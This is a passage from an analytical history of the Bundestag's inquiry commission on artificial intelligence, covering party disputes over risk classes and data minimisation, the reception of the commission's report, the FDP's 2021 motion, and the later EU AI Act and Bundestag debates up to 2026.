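The two sides were closer than this suggests. Korkmaz-Emre's own examples, a self-driving car and the selection of news, were contexts of use, and Schön also wanted rules to reduce risks. They disagreed about whether one scale should apply across all sectors. A common scale would give people similar protection against similar dangers and would cover uses that no existing authority is responsible for. Sector-specific rules can draw on specialist knowledge and are less likely to treat a harmless product as dangerous because it resembles a harmful one.

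The agreed text combines elements of both positions. The commission left most supervision to the sectors, as the CDU/CSU wanted, but it also limited special requirements to "high-risk" applications. That is already a two-class scheme, and someone still has to decide which systems belong in the higher class.

Brandenburg's objection concerned when to regulate, while Schön's concerned how to sort the systems. He did not mention risk classes in his speech. The two questions are separate, because regulation that depends on the context of use can also apply in advance. Many medical devices, for instance, must meet safety requirements before they reach patients. The FDP and the CDU/CSU both feared overregulation, but they did not necessarily want the same rules.

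One of Brandenburg's two arguments was that AI was not yet common enough in Germany for citizens to form their own judgement, and that people only become competent to judge a technology by using it. According to the Bundestag summary of the work and education group's findings, only 6 per cent of companies in Germany used AI or had introduced it in 2020, which supports his claim that AI was not yet common.

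But many citizens can encounter AI even when few companies use it. The FDP group itself wrote in 2018 that web search and voice assistants had already brought AI into daily life. People also learn little from using a technology when they do not know it is there. A job applicant whom software has ranked low may never learn of the ranking or be able to judge whether it was fair. The disclosure Korkmaz-Emre demanded would help, and it would require a rule to be adopted early.

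He also argued that Germany was not a leader in many areas of AI. He said calling for regulation was "a bit like" being last in a race and demanding a speed limit for the others. The comparison has some force against a purely German law, which would slow German companies but not foreign competitors in their home markets. It is weaker against the common European approach the commission recommended, because EU rules can also bind American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe.

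His position had changed little since June 2018, when he used Carl Benz's first accident to argue against regulating too soon. In both speeches he defended late regulation mainly by pointing to what early rules might prevent. He said little about people a system might harm before rules were in place. Protecting them was the SPD's main reason for wanting graded duties.

### Data minimisation

The dispute over data minimisation was mainly between the CDU/CSU and the SPD. Under this GDPR principle, organisations may process only the personal data they need for a given purpose. Developers of learning systems often want large amounts of data and may not know in advance which data will be useful.

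Schön called for a move from data frugality to "data care", with shared pools of data and trustees to manage them. She said this would still protect people's rights. According to the Bundestag summary, her group had written a separate statement on the data chapter and the report's legal recommendations. She confirmed in the debate that the group had argued there for a data policy more open to innovation. Korkmaz-Emre replied that the GDPR protects people, not data. Without saying whose statements she meant, she said she was astonished that some separate statements would delete data minimisation or purpose limitation, the rule that ties data to the purpose for which an organisation collected them.

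The majority kept both principles. It wanted to clarify how the GDPR applies to AI but to leave its fundamental principles untouched.

Neither Brandenburg nor Kluckert took a position on data minimisation in the debate, and Korkmaz-Emre's remark is not evidence that the FDP wanted to abolish it. The FDP group had called in September for anonymised and synthetic data, which would provide more training data without changing the principle, because the GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data.

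## How the recommendations were received and what followed

The Bundestag took note of the report, according to its minutes, but did not vote on it. At the end of the debate on 5 November 2020, Bundestag President Wolfgang Schäuble said that the parliamentary groups had already voted in the commission and that nobody had put a motion to the plenary.

Daniela Kolbe, who had chaired the commission, had opened the debate by asking the Bundestag to carry out the report's recommendations quickly. "The work only begins today," she said. Most of her colleagues had not sat on the commission, and she went through their fields one by one. She said health politicians would find concrete proposals for obtaining more health data and for using AI in pandemics, and she called the 800-page report "compulsory reading" for economic policy.

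### The other parties' verdicts

Peter Felser of the AfD called the report "only the smallest common denominator" of all the parliamentary groups, although his own group had approved it. That description is not quite fair, since a report containing only what everyone wanted would hardly have prompted 71 separate statements. Felser also feared that Europe would remain a "digital colony" of foreign technology companies, and he said that AI based on European values would need European hardware, software and networks.

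The Left abstained in the commission. Petra Sitte complained that her side had to keep pressing for the common good, and that the majority had in the end put Germany's position as a business location first. She also thought the report was too weak on climate change and social division, and too vague on weapons. The commission had used the word *Ächtung*, a term from international negotiations that can mean either condemnation or prohibition. The Left wanted the government to demand an immediate ban and negotiate from there.

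Several speakers reproached The Left for abstaining. Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU found it incomprehensible after such intensive work together, and the Bundestag minutes record that Brandenburg applauded this remark. Marc Biadacz, also of the CDU/CSU, would have preferred a clear yes or no. Jessica Tatti of The Left interjected that her group did not have to agree with the others on everything. Abstaining was reasonable, since The Left had helped to write the text but objected to its priorities.

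The Greens received the report more warmly. Anna Christmann said her group had successfully pushed for separate chapters on climate protection and Covid-19. She praised the report's European outlook, which she thought went further than the government's nationally focused strategy. But she said online participation had come "much too late", and the Greens had written a separate statement calling for clear rules on AI that decides which information and disinformation people see. Her colleague Danyal Bayaz thought the main lesson was that Germany needed a good data strategy. He said some figures on insolvencies were more than six months old and the latest tax data sometimes dated from 2014, so politicians were making economic decisions in the pandemic partly on outdated data.

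René Röspel of the SPD said the two fears he heard most often were that a machine would take someone's job and that an algorithm would make decisions about them. If robots replaced ten forklift drivers while twenty jobs appeared elsewhere, he said, the SPD still cared what happened to the ten. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), a press release in Röspel's name, lists four recommendations on work that the group counted as its successes. Three call for more research or discussion, and only the fourth, an expansion of co-determination, would give employees new rights.

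### Length and public reach

Brandenburg had criticised the report as 800 pages of paper for parliament's own use. Stefan Sauer, the deputy chair, disagreed, saying that the report was also for the general public because each project group's part included a summary. Brandenburg was more concerned with people who would never open the report and so would not see the summaries.

Some members nevertheless believed the commission had changed public opinion. Andreas Steier cited a survey by the industry association Bitkom in which 68 per cent of respondents saw AI mainly as an opportunity, up from 48 per cent three years earlier. The share who had never heard or read of AI had fallen from 22 per cent to 12 per cent within a year, and then to 5 per cent over the next two. He took these figures as a sign that the commission had made decisive progress on understanding and acceptance. But the steepest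 fall came before the commission had done most of its work, and it met largely in private for much of its term. Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU said in the November debate that it would be presumptuous to give the commission all the credit, though she believed parliament's attention had mattered.

### Industry and outside comment

On the day the commission handed over the report, Achim Berg, president of the association Bitkom, called it a "mammoth work" that gave a unique overview of the subject, and expected it to remain useful as a reference (Bitkom, 2020). He also wanted an AI education campaign and more emphasis on bringing AI into smaller companies and public offices.

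Berg said that calls for a separate AI law went "completely in the wrong direction". He wanted laws to be technology-neutral and high-risk uses to come under each sector's existing rules and authorities. The commission had largely taken the same view and had warned against blanket suspicion of AI in much the same words. Berg's criticism therefore applies more to supporters of a general risk scheme than to the agreed text. He did disagree with the majority on data, since he wanted "data availability and data sovereignty" to replace data frugality as the guiding principle, while the commission had left data minimisation in place.

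In *Ist die künstliche Intelligenz (KI) ein trojanisches Pferd für Demokratie*, a comment on the report in a business informatics journal, Bülchmann (2021) asked whether AI was a Trojan horse for democracy and personal freedom. Members of parliament had raised parts of this question. Christmann worried about disinformation on social media, and Felser about systems that suppress unwelcome opinions.

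### The first results and the revised strategy

In the November debate, Durz named two recommendations that the coalition was already putting into practice. One was to reform competition law to limit the power of large technology companies. The other was to give researchers access to social networks' data, without which they could not properly study how opinions form online. He promised that the coalition would do everything it could to write a research clause into the Network Enforcement Act, Germany's law on illegal content on social media.

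The competition reform took effect in January 2021, and the amended Network Enforcement Act, which included a research clause, followed in June. The commission can't have prompted the competition reform, which was already a central coalition project when the report appeared. It more plausibly had some influence on the research clause, because Durz presented the clause as a sign that the coalition took the report seriously.

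The government adopted its revised AI strategy on 2 December 2020, five weeks after the date of the final report. The Bundestag committee report of 2021 records that the government later told the research committee it had followed the commission's deliberations closely and had taken the recommendations into account. The government did not say which recommendations it meant or what it had changed because of them. It had already agreed on an update in November 2018, and it also drew on seven expert forums.

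The new money, however, came from the coalition leaders' decision on 3 June 2020 to raise federal investment in AI from three to five billion euros by 2025, as part of an economic recovery package. The strategy's new priorities included sustainability, climate protection, fighting the pandemic and European cooperation, all of which the commission had also covered. The SPD was pleased that the strategy now gave prominence to the common good and the climate, which the commission had argued over intensively.

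### The FDP's motion on technological maturity

The FDP group returned to the subject with a motion led by Brandenburg and dated 13 April 2021 (Bundestag paper 19/28430). The group asked for "technological maturity" (technologische Mündigkeit), meaning that citizens should understand technology well enough to make free decisions about it. It wrote that many people knew their everyday applications contained AI, but not which data these systems used or how they worked. Brandenburg had argued in November that people become competent judges of a technology only by using it, and the motion combined such use with education.

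Although the motion does not mention the commission, several of its 18 demands came almost word for word from the commission's project groups, as Andreas Steier's summary of their recommendations shows. They include advice centres and "AI trainers" for smaller companies, a European data infrastructure with open standards, and investment in mobile networks. The health group had recommended quickly harmonising data protection law "for the health sector". The FDP changed this to "for all areas of application", which greatly widened the demand.

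The FDP differed from the commission on education. The project group on work, education and research wanted computer science to be a compulsory school subject, while the FDP wanted to integrate computing, media skills and the study of data into existing subjects. The FDP also wanted rooms for experiments in every educational institution, and proposed a contract to equip secondary schools with technology such as holography, robotics and 3D printing, with milestones to measure progress. Its model for adults was Finland's online course "Elements of AI". This proposal was more ambitious than the campaign about AI's opportunities that the group had requested in 2018, because it aimed to teach people how the technology works as well as to increase acceptance.

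The most original demand was for a digital *Beipackzettel*, the leaflet that comes with a medicine. It would tell people which categories of data an AI application processes and produces, but the system's exact workings would remain a trade secret. The group believed that this, together with existing GDPR rights to information, would let people understand and assess a result. That seems optimistic, because a loan applicant might learn that the software had used income and address to produce a credit score, but not how much the address had counted or whether the score was fair.

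The group again opposed ex-ante regulation. It argued that AI was not a "risk technology", but that in risky areas lawmakers should examine whether rules were needed and close any gaps in liability. It wanted certification to begin with existing standards for other systems. But in the same paragraph, it asked the government to specify what requirements systems in risky areas must meet. Those requirements would themselves be ex-ante rules, unless the government waited for harm to occur before setting them.

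The group now gave a particular hospital, a training company and a stretch of motorway as examples of its regulatory free spaces. The motion does not specify which rules researchers could ignore there or who would protect the patients and drivers.

Parts of the motion were out of date. The group asked for faster work on updating the AI strategy, but the government had already adopted the update in December. The group also asked for changes to the draft competition law, but the law had been in force for three months.

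### The committee debate of May 2021

The research committee discussed the motion on 5 May 2021 together with the revised strategy. Brandenburg was again a rapporteur, and the committee's report again attributes arguments only to the parliamentary groups. The FDP praised the new strategy for its long and largely sensible list of projects, its European context and its better funding. It also counted 23 sentences in the text that began with "We want", and asked for figures on how many people the government's information services had reached.

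The SPD replied that the government was already meeting several of the motion's demands, citing programmes for AI in small companies and universities and an AI-based tool for training teachers. The Greens objected that the motion lacked a European initiative and contained regulatory proposals of its own, which surprised them coming from the FDP. The first objection was too sweeping, since the motion called for European data infrastructure and a common European legal framework for competition. The second had more substance because the FDP, despite opposing ex-ante regulation, had asked the government to propose rules on transparency and access to data just as the EU was preparing a law for all member states.

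All the other groups voted against the motion, and the committee recommended that the Bundestag reject it. The FDP had less support than in 2018, when the Greens and the AfD abstained on its motion.

The FDP and the Greens complained about how slowly the government was spending the money. The Greens said that it had paid out only 137 million euros in 2020, and that at this pace five billion would last about 35 years. The government answered that projects run for several years and usually need only about a tenth of their funding in the first year. It also reported that it had filled 45 new AI professorships. The 2018 strategy had promised 100.

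### Risk classes in European law

The European Commission presented its proposal for an AI law on 21 April 2021, eight days after the FDP's motion. The German government told the research committee that it preferred a European approach to a purely national one, and that the rules should depend on the application and not hinder innovation.

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act bans a few practices, imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. Software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. The Act therefore uses a common scale across sectors, as the SPD had wanted, but it classes many systems as high-risk according to the context in which they are used, which had been the CDU/CSU's concern. The inquiry commission had also recommended a common European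 strategy on risk. This similarity is not evidence that the inquiry commission influenced the Act, because the European Commission had already consulted on a white paper in the summer of 2020, before the German report appeared.

By January 2023, the FDP was governing with the SPD and the Greens, and Brandenburg was a state secretary in the research ministry. In its *Positionspapier der Freien Demokraten im Deutschen Bundestag* (2023), its contribution to the negotiations on the Act, the FDP parliamentary group expressly welcomed a uniform legal framework. It also accepted a high-risk class whose systems must undergo a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the legal requirements. This was a clear move away from the 2021 motion, because such checks are a form of ex-ante regulation.

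The group tried instead to keep the class small and the duties light. It wanted a narrow definition of AI that excluded conventional software, and it wanted most companies to assess their own high-risk systems, without new external inspection bodies. It also called for a "learning" regulation, under which the European Commission could downgrade a system that proved harmless to fundamental rights. The paper includes no matching power to upgrade a system that proved more dangerous than expected.

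The FDP parliamentary group called for stricter rules on surveillance, with bans on biometric recognition in public spaces and on automated scoring of citizens by the state. The governing parties had promised both bans in their coalition agreement. The FDP had already rejected mass surveillance in its September 2020 motion, but it now supported prohibiting particular uses of AI by law.

The group also explained regulatory free spaces more clearly. It said companies in them should be able to apply the GDPR and the AI Act more flexibly, and should record what they learned so that lawmakers could improve the rules. For general-purpose systems, which people can use for many tasks, the group accepted realistic requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The original providers would have to share information about these with companies that put the systems on the market. The paper mentions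 ChatGPT, which had appeared two months earlier, as an example of how fast AI was developing.

### The Bundestag in 2026

The AI Act applies directly as an EU regulation, but each member state must still set up at least one regulatory sandbox and decide which authorities will enforce the Act. *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Hausding, 2026) announced a Bundestag debate and vote for 11 June 2026 on the government's bill to implement the Act (paper 21/4594). The FDP had no vote because it had lost all its seats in the 2025 election.

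On 25 September 2026, the Bundestag held a topical debate on AI regulation at the Greens' request. Members of several groups called for more safety and greater independence in AI, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). The Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) summarises the debate in two questions: whether developers in Germany have enough *Beinfreiheit* ("legroom"), and what has become of the state's promise to protect people. Brandenburg had used the word *Beinfreiheit* in 2020 to describe what the FDP wanted for start-ups. Newer questions followed in October, when the AfD asked the government about the risks of large language models after learning how quickly Anthropic's model Mythos could find weaknesses in existing code, as the Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026) reports. The Greens demanded binding safety requirements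 for powerful and increasingly autonomous systems, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026). *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Hausding, 2026) gives 13 November as the date of the first debate on their motion, paper 21/8810.
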